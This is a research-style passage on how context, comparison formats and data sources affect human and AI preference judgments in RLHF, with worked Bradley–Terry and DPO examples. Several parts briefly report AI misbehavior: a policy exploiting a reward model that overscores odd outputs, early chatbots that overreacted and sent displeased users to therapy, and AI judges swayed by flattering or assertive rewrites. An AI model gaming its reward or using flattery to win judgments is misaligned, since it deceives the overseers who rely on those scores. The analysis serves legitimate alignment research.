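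In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins reports that recruiters with the better AI performed worse than those with the weaker one. They spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed the AI's recommendations blindly and didn't improve with practice. Recruiters with the weaker AI stayed more alert and got better at working with it.

Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which better AI gives people less reason to make an effort, so the combined result can get worse. Suppose a reviewer who checks the AI's work corrects 80% of its errors, but only bothers to check if that would correct at least 6 errors per hundred cases. If the AI is right 90% of the time, checking would correct 8 errors, so the reviewer checks and accuracy rises to 98%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, checking would correct only 4, so the reviewer trusts the AI and accuracy stays at 95%. This happens only within limits,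 since an AI that is right 99% of the time beats both results even if nobody checks it.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment with the robot arm, by contrast, people were more vigilant with the better robot. The effort of checking may explain the difference. People could see where the arm was heading, and the better robot needed only an occasional push. A recruiter has to read the whole résumé to find out whether the AI is wrong, and the AI is usually right.

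The recruiters were judging job candidates, not the AI, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how people rate a model's behavior. But evaluators who see a suggested grade beside each answer are in much the same position, and so are programmers who review changes from a coding agent that is usually right. If such reviewers have stopped reading closely, telling them to be stricter may make them flag more items, but it won't do much to help them tell which ones are faulty.

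## Whether comparing outputs side by side removes the effect

RLHF teams mostly ask evaluators which of two outputs is better, not how good each one is. If watching half an hour of crashes leads an evaluator to score every driver two points higher, their choice between two driving clips should stay the same. By this reasoning, context effects are a problem for scores, and most RLHF avoids them.

For a shift like this one, the argument is correct, because only the gap between the two values enters the formula that Christiano and colleagues used. The formula is called the *Bradley–Terry model*, and *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) describes it as a common assumption about annotators in RLHF. In a shorter form, it is

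$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With a gap of 0.5, for example, the evaluator picks A 62% of the time.

But *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) points out that teams using this model usually go beyond its formula and assume that judgments from different annotators, framings and contexts are interchangeable, so one label per pair is enough. This assumption fails if context does anything other than add the same amount to both outputs' scores.

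### Stretches, strength labels and ties

Context can also change how large a difference looks to an evaluator. If Ana has spent the morning judging drivers of almost equal skill, small differences may look twice as large to her. The gap of 0.5 becomes 1, and she picks A 73% of the time instead of 62%. A still wins a majority vote, but the reward model learns a larger gap. If half the labels come from evaluators who see a gap of 0.5 and half from evaluators who see a gap of 1, the reward model will fit a probability of about 68% and a gap of 0.74, which matches neither group. The size of the gap matters whenever training balances the reward against something else, such as a penalty for changing the model being trained too much.

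Some teams also ask evaluators how much better the chosen output is, and those labels depend on how far the evaluator's scale is stretched. Suppose an evaluator calls gaps below 0.3 a tie, gaps from 0.3 to 0.8 "slightly better", and larger gaps "much better". If the scale doubles, a gap of 0.5 becomes 1.0 and its label changes from "slightly better" to "much better". A gap of 0.2 becomes 0.4, which changes a tie into a preference. A team that discards ties would then train on different pairs depending on what its evaluators had seen earlier.

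It isn't clear how reliably the range of options people see affects their choices. If it does, a very good third option that people can see but not choose should widen the range and make options A and B look more alike. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* reports conflicting results from past experiments, in which a more valuable third option sometimes made people choose A over B more often and sometimes less often.

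### When a criterion gains or loses weight

Shifting or stretching an evaluator's rating scale can't change which output they prefer, but changing how much each criterion counts can. The following case is derived from assumed weights, not from an experiment.

Suppose an evaluator compares two answers side by side. Answer A is 2 points more fluent than answer B, and B is 1 point more accurate. Early in training, many answers are garbled, so the evaluator gives fluency a weight of 0.6 and accuracy 0.4. A leads by 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, and the evaluator picks it 69% of the time. Months later, nearly every answer reads well, so the evaluator concentrates on the facts, with weights of 0.2 for fluency and 0.8 for accuracy. When the evaluator compares the same two answers, A now trails by 0.4 and is picked 40% of the time. A reward model trained on the later labels would score B higher.

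A theory based on ranges predicts a flip in the opposite direction. Suppose the evaluator judges each difference as a fraction of the range seen recently. When fluency varies over 10 points and accuracy over 4, A's 2-point advantage in fluency counts as 0.2 and B's 1-point advantage in accuracy counts as 0.25, so B wins. If recent outputs are all polished and fluency varies over only 4 points, A's advantage counts as 0.5, so A wins.

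The closest evidence comes from experiments in *The Role of Task and Context in Preference Measurement*, where people evaluated apartments by monthly rent and distance to campus. Some people saw a narrow range of rents and a wide range of distances, and others saw the opposite. Preferences between the same two apartments reversed from one context to the other, in choices as well as ratings. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* illustrates the range explanation with commute times. The difference between a 10-minute and a 26-minute commute covers the whole range if commutes run from 10 to 26 minutes, but only about a third of it if they run from 1 to 50.

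But range may not be the whole explanation. *Choice in Context* (Simonson and Tversky, 1992) cites an experiment in which widening the range had no significant effect on choices, while changing the rate of exchange between two attributes did. The paper's own experiments varied that rate. Students first chose between pairs of computers in which extra memory cost either $4 or $0.50 per kilobyte. Both groups then chose from an identical pair in which it cost $2 per kilobyte. Of those who had seen expensive memory, 52% took the computer with more memory, compared with 18% of those who had seen cheap memory. Seeing one earlier pair influenced choices about as much as seeing three.

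Simonson and Tversky accept that it may be sensible for earlier prices to affect a buyer's choice, because the buyer can use them to judge whether $2 is a good deal. They find it harder to justify a similar result with gifts of cash and coupons for books or CDs. When earlier pairs had traded one coupon for $5, 73% of people later chose the gift with more cash, compared with 47% when earlier pairs had traded one coupon for $15. The value of $10 to the person choosing shouldn't depend on those earlier offers. In RLHF, an evaluator who has just seen pairs in which each extra correct fact came with a large loss of clarity might be more willing to accept a smaller loss per fact.

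Evaluators of language models also change their criteria as they work. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine professionals grade a model that extracted the names of well-known people and things from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them had a criterion that every extracted item should be a proper noun. They first failed any output that broke it, but after seeing how often this happened, they wanted to pass outputs in which most items were proper nouns.

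Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift* and regard it as more than a mistake, because people partly find out what they want by looking at outputs. One participant twice gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades, which made the grades less accurate. These professionals gave single outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the study doesn't show that choices between pairs would reverse. But a person who has decided that a fault is minor will presumably treat it as minor in a comparison too.

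### A third option

Some teams have evaluators rank several answers at once and then split the ranking into pairs. The Bradley–Terry formula for comparing two answers includes no other answer, so under this formula a third answer shouldn't affect which of the two an evaluator prefers.

In one of Simonson and Tversky's experiments, adding a third option changed how people chose between the first two. People chose microwave ovens from a catalog. When the options were an Emerson and a Panasonic, both at 35% off, 57% chose the Emerson and 43% the Panasonic. Another group could also choose a larger Panasonic at only 10% off. In that group, 13% chose the larger Panasonic, but the first Panasonic's share rose to 60% and the Emerson's fell to 27%. Everyone had looked at all the ovens beforehand, so the third option gave them no new information about the market. Each group had 60 people, and the rise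 in the first Panasonic's share was significant only on a one-sided test.

*Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) shows that a reversal like this can be the best policy for someone who can estimate values only roughly, so it doesn't prove that people are irrational. If an evaluator can't tell whether A or B is better but can see that A beats C, that is some evidence in A's favor.

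Language models also show third-option effects. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had two Llama 3 models rank answers in sets of three, then swapped the third answer for another. The models reversed their preference between the other two answers in 7% to 17% of cases, more often when the swapped answer was listed first. Some of these reversals probably involved near-ties that any change to the prompt would have flipped.

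People may even be more sensitive to context when making a choice than when stating a value. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* reports 22 studies in which context affected people's choices more than it affected the prices they were willing to pay. The paper attributes this to people thinking of comparable goods elsewhere when they name a price, which weakens the influence of the options in front of them. Scores from 1 to 5 have no market prices to compare against, so ratings may not be less affected by context in the same way.

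### The same outputs apart and together

Putting two outputs side by side also changes which qualities people notice. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment in which people said what salary they would pay a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the required language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. People who saw both candidates offered more to the experienced one ($33,200 against $31,200). When each person saw only one candidate, the one with better grades received higher offers ($32,700 against $26,800).

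Few people know whether having written 70 programs is a lot until they see someone who has written 10, whereas a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 looks good by itself. Hsee and colleagues conclude that qualities that are hard to judge alone count for more in a comparison. Comparison can help an evaluator notice something important, but it can also draw attention to a difference that users would not notice, because they normally see only one answer.

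The effect can determine whether an evaluation detects a difference at all. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, collected ratings of 200 short stories by humans and 200 by GPT-2, an early language model, written from the same prompts. Crowd workers rated each story from 1 to 5. Some saw only human stories, some only GPT-2's, and some one of each together. Three English teachers rated all the human stories and, a week later, all of GPT-2's. The range in the first column covers three groups of workers who did the same task on different days.

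| | Workers, apart: human | Workers, apart: GPT-2 | Workers, together: human | Workers, together: GPT-2 | Teachers, apart: human | Teachers, apart: GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 3.86–4.00 | 3.94 | 3.83 | 3.82 | 4.50 | 4.56 |
| Coherence | 3.92–4.11 | 3.82 | 3.83 | 3.39 | 4.38 | 3.73 |
| Relevance to prompt | 3.46–3.71 | 3.44 | 3.49 | 2.70 | 3.82 | 2.54 |
| Likability | 3.37–3.73 | 3.42 | 3.48 | 2.99 | 3.69 | 2.96 |

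When workers saw the stories separately, GPT-2's scores were close enough to the human stories' scores that the conclusion depended on which day's ratings of the human stories the researchers used. When workers saw the stories side by side, they scored GPT-2's significantly lower on everything except grammar, which really was similar. Most of the change came from harsher scores for GPT-2. An ordinary contrast effect would also have raised the human stories' scores, but those hardly moved or fell slightly. The workers seem to have recognized the faults in GPT-2's stories only when they had a better story for comparison.

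The teachers rated the two kinds of story separately, but the gap between their ratings was wider than for workers who saw both kinds side by side. Expertise is the obvious explanation, but the teachers had also rated 200 human stories before they started on GPT-2's, while the workers who rated only GPT-2's stories had rated none. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard and had to adjust it again for GPT-2. They thought seeing the two kinds side by side would have been easier.

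### Several translations on one screen

Evaluators can also score outputs side by side instead of choosing between them. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked errors in English-to-Japanese translations and scored each translation from 0 to 100. The translations came from nine AI systems and a human, and the translators saw one, two, three or four at a time. When they saw three instead of one, they took 54 seconds per passage instead of 78, and two translators' scores for the same translation differed by 17 points on average instead of 20.

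| Translations on screen | Best system (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Human translation | Weakest system (Laniqo) | Rank of human translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.4 | 75.5 | 58.0 | 5th |
| 2 | 85.4 | 81.2 | 68.7 | tied for 4th |
| 3 | 83.2 | 81.3 | 64.5 | 3rd |
| 4 | 82.5 | 81.1 | 66.0 | 3rd |

(With two on the screen, a system called Algharb scored slightly above Gemini.)

Every translation scored higher when shown alongside others than when shown alone. The weakest gained the most, so the gap between Gemini and Laniqo shrank from 22 points to between 16 and 19. This is the reverse of what happened to GPT-2's stories. The translators also marked fewer errors per passage when they saw several translations, so they may have given higher scores because they looked less closely at each one.

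Zouhar and colleagues tested for contrast by comparing a system's scores when stronger or weaker translations shared the screen. Stronger neighbors lowered the score by only about half a point out of 100. The researchers consider this negligible, especially because software chose the neighbors at random. But each translator saw every translation of a document, spread over several screens, so the half point measures only the effect of sharing a screen with a good translation. The test didn't measure the effect of seeing mostly good or mostly bad ones. The change in the human translation's rank suggests that the format mattered more than the neighbors.

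### Preferences against rubrics

Comparisons can also be more sensitive than scores. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, then asked 51 lawyers to judge them. For some tasks, a lawyer scored each answer with a rubric, an expert-written list of points to award or deduct. For others, the lawyer chose the better answer in each pair.

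| | Rubric scores | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The correlation is much higher than the win rate because it pools many lawyers' judgments of each task. Individual choices were noisy, and a lawyer agreed with the majority of the others only 66% of the time.

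The better answers also tended to be longer. In 300 further comparisons, the researchers reversed which answer was longer, and estimated that about 66% of the preferences' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that applies to the overall win rate, lawyers would pick the better answer only about 56% of the time without help from length, close to the rubrics' 54%. The comparison with the rubrics is imperfect, because length may have helped the rubric scores too, and a longer legal answer may be better because it covers more. Yang and colleagues also note that the rubrics may not have matched the qualities varied in the study.

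Tripathi and colleagues, by contrast, found that pairwise choices were easier to sway than separate scores. They had four language models judge pairs of answers, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its content. This reversed about 35% of the pairwise choices but only 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores. The gap is partly due to the coarse scoring scale, since two answers with the same score can't easily swap places. But when an assertive answer broke one of the user's formatting instructions, separate scores still identified the better answer about as reliably as before, while pairwise choices became much less accurate.

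The two studies are consistent if comparison amplifies whatever differs between two outputs, which would improve judgments when the difference is quality and worsen them when it is tone. Neither study varied what evaluators had seen earlier, so their preferences could still depend on that context even if they reflect quality more accurately.

### How much one comparison reveals

Once a team has decided to use comparisons, it has to decide how different the two outputs should be. In the Bradley–Terry model, the amount that one choice reveals about the gap has a simple formula. Let $\Delta = r_A - r_B$ and $p = \sigma(\Delta)$, and let $y$ be 1 if the evaluator picks A and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the choice and its slope are

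$$\ell = y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{d\Delta} = y - p$$

The slope simplifies because $dp/d\Delta = p(1-p)$. Statisticians define the information in an observation as the variance of this slope, which here is

$$I = p(1-p)$$

| Gap | Chance of picking A | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 |

Comparing two equally good outputs provides more than five times as much information as comparing two whose quality differs by 3. When nearly everyone prefers the better output, another vote for it does little to show whether the gap is 3 or 4.

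Near-equal pairs are nevertheless hard to label well. Information measures how much a choice helps to estimate the gap, not how likely the choice is to favor the better output. With a gap of 0.1, an evaluator picks the worse output 47.5% of the time, so a single label per pair is close to random. Putting the estimated gap two standard errors above zero would take about 1,600 comparisons, compared with about 20 for a true gap of 1.

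Close pairs are also the easiest to bias, for the same mathematical reason. A small bias moves the probability in proportion to the slope $dp/d\Delta$, which also equals $p(1-p)$. If a confident tone adds 0.2 to one output's value, it raises that output's chance of being chosen from 50% to 55% when the two are otherwise equal, but only from 95.3% to 96.1% when that output already leads by 3. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found a similar pattern in an AI model that chose labels for customers' banking questions. Adding an option that wasn't a copy of an existing one changed the model's top choice in 5–6% of all items, but in 14–16% of contested ones.

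When two answers followed the instructions equally well, the language models that Tripathi and colleagues tested as evaluators declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of side-by-side comparisons, although they gave the two answers identical scores 85% to 93% of the time when they judged them separately.

Two outputs can also be nearly equal overall because each is better at something different, as when one is more fluent and the other more accurate. The label then depends on how the evaluator weighs the two qualities that day. If one output is both more fluent and more accurate, the choice stays the same however the evaluator weighs them.

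## Training experiments on preference data of different quality and source

As a model improves, more pairs of its outputs are nearly equal in quality. Two companies recorded this while training early chatbots. Such pairs are the hardest to label, and their labels are the easiest to bias.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models, saw two replies at each turn and picked the more helpful one. The comparisons came in three sets, each with better replies than the last. The final column shows how often a reward model trained on all three sets matched the workers' choices on comparisons held out of its training.

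| Set | Source of the replies | Comparisons | Agreement with workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The starting model | 44,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | The starting model's best reply out of several (usually 16), as scored by an early reward model | 52,000 | 70% |
| Online | Models trained with RLHF and updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 67% |

Agreement also fell when Bai and colleagues looked only at pairs in which both replies scored highly. They give three reasons: good replies differ in subtler ways, the training data contained few very good replies, and two high-scoring replies usually have similar scores.

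*Llama 2* shows a similar trend in the labels themselves. Meta's annotators judged 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. In each comparison, they picked the better of two answers and marked it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Over the batches, the share of the weakest label rose sharply and the share of the strongest fell. Meta's researchers explain that as the models improved, annotators more often had to choose between two equally good answers.

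The helpfulness reward model's accuracy depended heavily on these labels.

| Annotator's label | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 54.7% |

Overall accuracy can therefore fall even if neither the evaluators nor the reward model gets worse. Suppose the four labels, from strongest to weakest, make up 30%, 30%, 25% and 15% of an early batch, and 10%, 25%, 35% and 30% of a late one. With the accuracies in the table, overall accuracy drops from 67.9% to 62.7%.

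### Smaller gaps or different evaluators?

Either the outputs became more alike or the evaluators became worse at telling them apart. Adding the evaluator's sensitivity $s$ to the Bradley–Terry model shows why the choices alone can't settle this:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(s\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

If $s$ is 1 and the typical gap shrinks from 1.05 to 0.71, the better reply's chance of winning falls from 74% to 67%, like the agreement rates in Anthropic's data. The chance falls by the same amount if the gap stays at 1.05 and $s$ drops from 1 to 0.68. The choices depend only on the product of $s$ and the gap, so they can't show which of the two changed. To find out, a team would need evaluators to judge some of the same pairs early and late, and neither team reports doing this.

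Other things also changed during data collection. Bai and colleagues say that their pool of workers changed and probably improved, though experienced workers may also have steered conversations toward more esoteric subjects. Meta added annotators over time and asked them to write simple prompts at first and harder ones later. The average answer grew from 159 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the first batch to 259 in the last.

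Even so, a real narrowing in the range of response quality probably explains much of the drift in Meta's labels. Range-equalizing bias predicts that annotators would stretch their scale to fit the narrower range. Small differences would then have looked larger, and "significantly better" would have remained common. It became rarer, so any stretching was too weak to hide the narrowing. Harder prompts and longer answers could still explain part of the change.

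Anthropic's records may also show a context effect. When workers compared several of the company's weaker models, their ratings of the models were closer together than in an earlier, similar test. Bai and colleagues mainly point to a change in how the models generated text, but also mention that workers' expectations may have changed because most of their recent conversations had been with better models. Similarly, older synthetic voices scored closer together when listeners heard them among modern ones.

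Meta trained its reward model to put a wider margin between two answers when annotators had called one "significantly better" than when they had called it "slightly better". If context changes how readily annotators use the stronger label, it also changes the margins used in training. The better version of these margins raised accuracy only from 62.5% to 63.0%, so a team that doubts its strength labels would lose little accuracy by ignoring them.

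### Why the current model's outputs help

A reward model trained only on judgments of early behavior can miss what matters later in training, as happened when Christiano and colleagues collected all their judgments at the start. A policy trained to maximize the reward from such a model may also find odd behavior that the model scores too highly.

Bai and colleagues tested how far a reward model could be trusted by splitting their early comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained a chatbot to score well on one reward model and used the other as a check. The two sets of scores agreed until the chatbot had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave it higher scores than the other did. Both reward models were trained on comparisons from workers hired in the same way, so they may have shared some errors that this test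 couldn't reveal.

*The Importance of Online Data*, by Song, Swamy and colleagues, gives a theoretical reason for collecting outputs during training. Methods that learn only from a fixed set of comparisons need those comparisons to cover the whole space of possible outputs to be sure of finding the best policy. Reinforcement learning on fresh outputs needs coverage only of the outputs that policies fairly close to the starting model would produce.

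The best-known fixed-data method is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model itself to make chosen outputs more likely relative to rejected ones. For each pair, it minimizes

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen output and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives an output, $\pi_0$ is the probability that the starting model gives it, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model.

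Only the difference between the two logarithms matters. If training doubles the probability of the chosen output and halves that of the rejected one, the term in square brackets is $\ln 4$. It is also $\ln 4$ if training halves the probability of the chosen output and cuts that of the rejected one to an eighth. In the second case both outputs become less likely, and the freed probability goes to other outputs that perhaps nobody has judged. The team could see what those outputs are by drawing new samples from the model.

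### The 2024 comparisons

Much of the case for on-policy data comes from two 2024 papers. One of them, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), compared online and offline training on four public datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Both used the same loss function, which is related to DPO. Offline training used the outputs already in the dataset, while online training sampled pairs of new outputs from the current model and used a preference model, trained on the same dataset, to pick the better output in each pair.

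Online training generally did better than offline training when the models had moved equally far from their starting point, and its best results were also better. This was true even though the online runs received no additional information about preferences and only applied what was already in the dataset to more relevant outputs. The preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original data, which may help explain why online training eventually made the outputs worse.

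Tang and colleagues then changed the data for offline training to find out what it lacked.

| Data for offline training | Result |
|---|---|
| Every output from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on the general chat dataset |
| Both outputs from the model at the end of online training | A slight gain over the starting model, with a low win rate |
| One output from early in online training, one from the end | No clear benefit from the larger difference |
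| One output from the starting model, one from early in online training | Much better than the row above, but not consistently better than the original data |

It helped most if at least one of the two outputs in a pair was typical of the starting model. High-quality outputs alone weren't enough, and neither was a large difference between the two. The data didn't have to be perfectly fresh, since performance held steady when the researchers shuffled the online data slightly and deteriorated only with heavier shuffling.

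In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied when training on fresh outputs from the model matters. In their simplest language tasks, the reward depended only on an answer's length. One task rewarded the shortest possible answers, which the starting model rarely gave, and another rewarded answers of average length, which it gave often.

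The researchers sampled between 64 and 256 outputs at a time and used 64 for each update. When they sampled 64, every update used outputs from the current model. When they sampled 256, the last of the four updates used outputs that were three updates old. Fresher outputs led to faster learning and better results when the reward was highest for very short answers, but made almost no difference when it was highest for answers of average length. The advantage was even larger when the reward model was trained on data unlike the starting model's outputs. Fresher outputs also helped in a more realistic test with a small language model and a reward model that imitated human preferences.

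A delay of three updates is much shorter than the weeks between human judgments and their use in training. But Tajwar and colleagues also found the same pattern when they compared fully offline DPO with a version that kept sampling new outputs. The new outputs helped when the starting model rarely produced good answers, and made little difference when it often did.

### How good must the chosen output be?

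The chosen answer in a pair can still be bad. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) tested how much this matters using two public datasets with several answers to each prompt. A reward model scored the answers' quality. In one set of experiments, the researchers always chose the best answer and paired it with rejected answers of lower and lower quality. In the other, they always rejected the worst answer and varied the chosen answer from moderate to high quality.

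The quality of the chosen answer influenced the trained model much more than the quality of the rejected answer did. Improving the chosen answer and worsening the rejected one both widen the gap between them, so if only the gap mattered, the two changes should have helped equally.

The paper also proves that DPO behaves approximately like simple imitation of the chosen outputs when these stay fixed and the rejected outputs are fresh samples from the model. At the start of training, DPO weights every pair equally and changes the model in proportion to $\nabla \ln \pi(y_w) - \nabla \ln \pi(y_l)$. If the rejected output is a random sample from the model, the second term averages to zero, just as the effect of a uniform deduction from every score does in COACH's updates. This leaves only the first term, which raises the probability of the chosen output, as imitation does. The second term does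 not average to zero if the rejected output is the *worse* of two samples from the model, because it is then no longer a typical sample. Comparisons between a model's own outputs can therefore teach it what to avoid, while pairing an expert's answer with an arbitrary output from the model mostly teaches imitation.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model, on pairs in which even the chosen answers came from weak models. When the chosen answers came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the trained model scored 0.4 points higher on average than one trained on the original Tülu 3 preference data, whose chosen answers were much better. When they came from a small Llama model, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose by 5.5 points, even though the Llama model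 was worse at these problems than Tülu-3-8B-SFT.

The two results are compatible because improving the chosen answer can help without being necessary, provided that the rejected answer is worse in an informative way. The weak pairs and the Tülu 3 data also differed in more than the quality of the chosen answers, so their similar results don't show that this quality is unimportant. The finding suggests that evaluators can still produce useful comparisons in a session full of poor outputs.

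Anthropic's comparisons of replies to harmful requests taught its models what not to do but gave them little guidance about what to do instead. Workers tried to provoke harmful replies and, at each turn, selected the *more* harmful of two, so conversations got worse as they went on. Training then treated the less harmful reply as the better one. Bai and colleagues report that, beyond the first turn, their models never saw a sophisticated response to a harmful request. Some early versions learned to exaggerate, and told users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy.

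Meta's safety data had a related problem. In 35% of the pairs, both answers were unsafe, including the one marked "better". The annotators had also recorded which answers were safe, and Meta added a training term that used these labels. The reward model then recognized 90.4% of unsafe answers, up from 73.0%, while its accuracy in comparisons rose by less than a percentage point. A team whose evaluators see mostly poor outputs may need them to judge whether each answer is acceptable as well as which is better, though context can shift pass/fail judgments too.

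### Mixing sources

A team might want to train on both the model's own outputs (on-policy data), which may show its current mistakes, and outputs from other sources (off-policy data), which may show answers it can't yet give. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) combined the two in DPO, with two datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, and two starting models. On-policy and off-policy data performed about equally well separately, and a balanced mixture did better than either.

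The mixture raised scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the answers, by 1.5 to 6.4 points over off-policy data alone. On benchmarks with reference answers, the average rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points. The smaller gain may be more trustworthy, since an AI judge can reward a style that doesn't make an answer more correct.

The best source may also depend on the model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* found that on-policy data were three times as effective as existing data for Llama-3, but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. The paper divides training into two stages. A model first acquires preferences, which diverse data helps with. It then refines them, and benefits from high-quality data. This would explain the results if Zephyr was still in the first stage.

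That seems inconsistent with Tajwar and colleagues' finding that fresh outputs help most when the starting model rarely gives good answers, but the number of samples may explain the discrepancy. If a model gives a good answer 1% of the time, only about 2% of pairs of its answers contain a good one, but a batch of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one. A reward model can score the whole batch with little compute. A person who sees two answers per prompt will mostly compare bad ones, so an answer from a stronger model may be the only good example available.

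Training on older outputs can also preserve skills. Meta trained each RLHF version of its chatbot, up to the third, only on the best answers from the version before. The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. Meta then included top answers from all earlier versions, which it says fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, though it gives no figures.

Teams can also change how they sample the two outputs in a pair. *PILAF* (2025) steers one output toward what training has made the current model more likely to produce and the other back toward the starting model, so that the comparison tests what training has changed. In an experiment that alternated between collecting comparisons and running DPO, this method reduced annotation and computing by more than 40%. The resulting models also scored higher and stayed closer to the starting model.

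### Who supplied the labels?

PILAF used a reward model in place of human annotators, so its reported reduction in annotation was a reduction in calls to that model. Most of these experiments used some substitute for human annotators.

| Work | What varied | Source of the preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tajwar and colleagues | Freshness of outputs and training method | Mainly length rules and a reward model |
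| Tang and colleagues | Source of outputs and distance from the starting model | A large preference model |
| *What Matters in Data for DPO?* | Quality of chosen and rejected answers | Reward-model scores |
| *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* | Strength of the models that wrote the answers | Which model wrote each answer |
| *SIMPLEMIX* | Share of on-policy data | For existing pairs, GPT-4 (UltraFeedback) or people (HelpSteer2) |
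| *PILAF* | How the two outputs were sampled | A fixed reward model |
| Bai and colleagues | Share of replies from improved models | People |

A fixed reward model gives an output the same score regardless of the quality of the outputs it scored before. Experiments that use one as the labeler can show what a model learns from different data, but not how earlier outputs affect people's judgments of later ones. A sampling method that reduces the number of labels needed by 40% in such an experiment could reduce it by less with people if it gives them many pairs of similar quality or changes which differences they notice.

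Researchers can't learn how the mix of answers affects evaluators by varying it after the labels have been collected, even if people gave those labels. For example, people rated the answers in HelpSteer2, but changing the share of those answers in a training set doesn't change what the raters saw. If a team instead varies the mix of sources that its evaluators see, the labels may change as well as the training data.

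Only the experiment by Bai and colleagues varied the mix using labels people gave while the models were improving. They trained one reward model on the 44,000 base comparisons and another on an equally large mixture of about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sets. They then trained a chatbot with each reward model, using the same settings, and had workers compare the two chatbots at several points in training. The workers clearly preferred the chatbot trained with the mixture's reward model.

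Both chatbots started from the model that had written the base replies, so the base data were on-policy at first and became less so as training changed the chatbots. The result therefore supports collecting new judgments as a model improves, even with human evaluators. If exposure to better replies made the workers' later labels worse, the harm was smaller than the benefit of the newer data. Exposure may also have improved the labels, but its effect can't be isolated because the quality of the replies, the pool of workers and their recent experience all changed together.

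The experiment didn't include a chatbot trained only on the newest comparisons, so it can't show that keeping the older ones helped. The evidence for keeping them comes from *SIMPLEMIX* and Meta's trouble with rhymes, and neither tests how people judge old and new outputs in the same session. The evidence supports regularly asking people about the current model's outputs more strongly than it supports any particular proportion of older or outside material.

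## Choosing what evaluators see and correcting what they say

A team that repeatedly collects feedback on its current model has to decide which outputs to show in each session and in what order, and it has to keep scores comparable from month to month. The easiest precautions are those taken before anyone gives a rating.

### Order, blocks and practice items

If software shuffles the queue separately for each evaluator, every output has the same chance of following a good or a poor one. Context then adds noise to the scores but doesn't favor particular outputs, and the noise shrinks when the team averages scores from several evaluators. The shuffles have to be separate because evaluators who see the same order may all shift their scores in the same direction.

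Shuffling takes almost no effort when items are independent. Evaluators need to read the turns of a conversation in sequence, but a team can still shuffle whole conversations. Shuffling doesn't help when nearly everything in the queue is good, because every order then gives evaluators much the same context.

Shuffling leaves the mix of quality in any short run to chance. If 30% of outputs are poor, a random run of ten contains no poor outputs about 3% of the time, and five or more about 15% of the time. A team can avoid this with balanced blocks, for example three poor, four middling and three good outputs in every ten, shuffled within the block. But the team must first sort the outputs by quality, usually with a reward model, and the model's mistakes will affect the mix. Balancing can also fail if evaluators notice the quota and assume that after three poor answers the rest of the block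 must be fine.

Blocks are harder to balance when evaluators need surrounding text. In the translation evaluations that Knowles and Lo studied, annotators read about ten consecutive sentences from one system at a time, and some scored only about 200 sentences in all, so they might not see output from every system. Giving each annotator the same sentences from every system would solve this, but Knowles and Lo reject it because rereading the same sentence is tiring.

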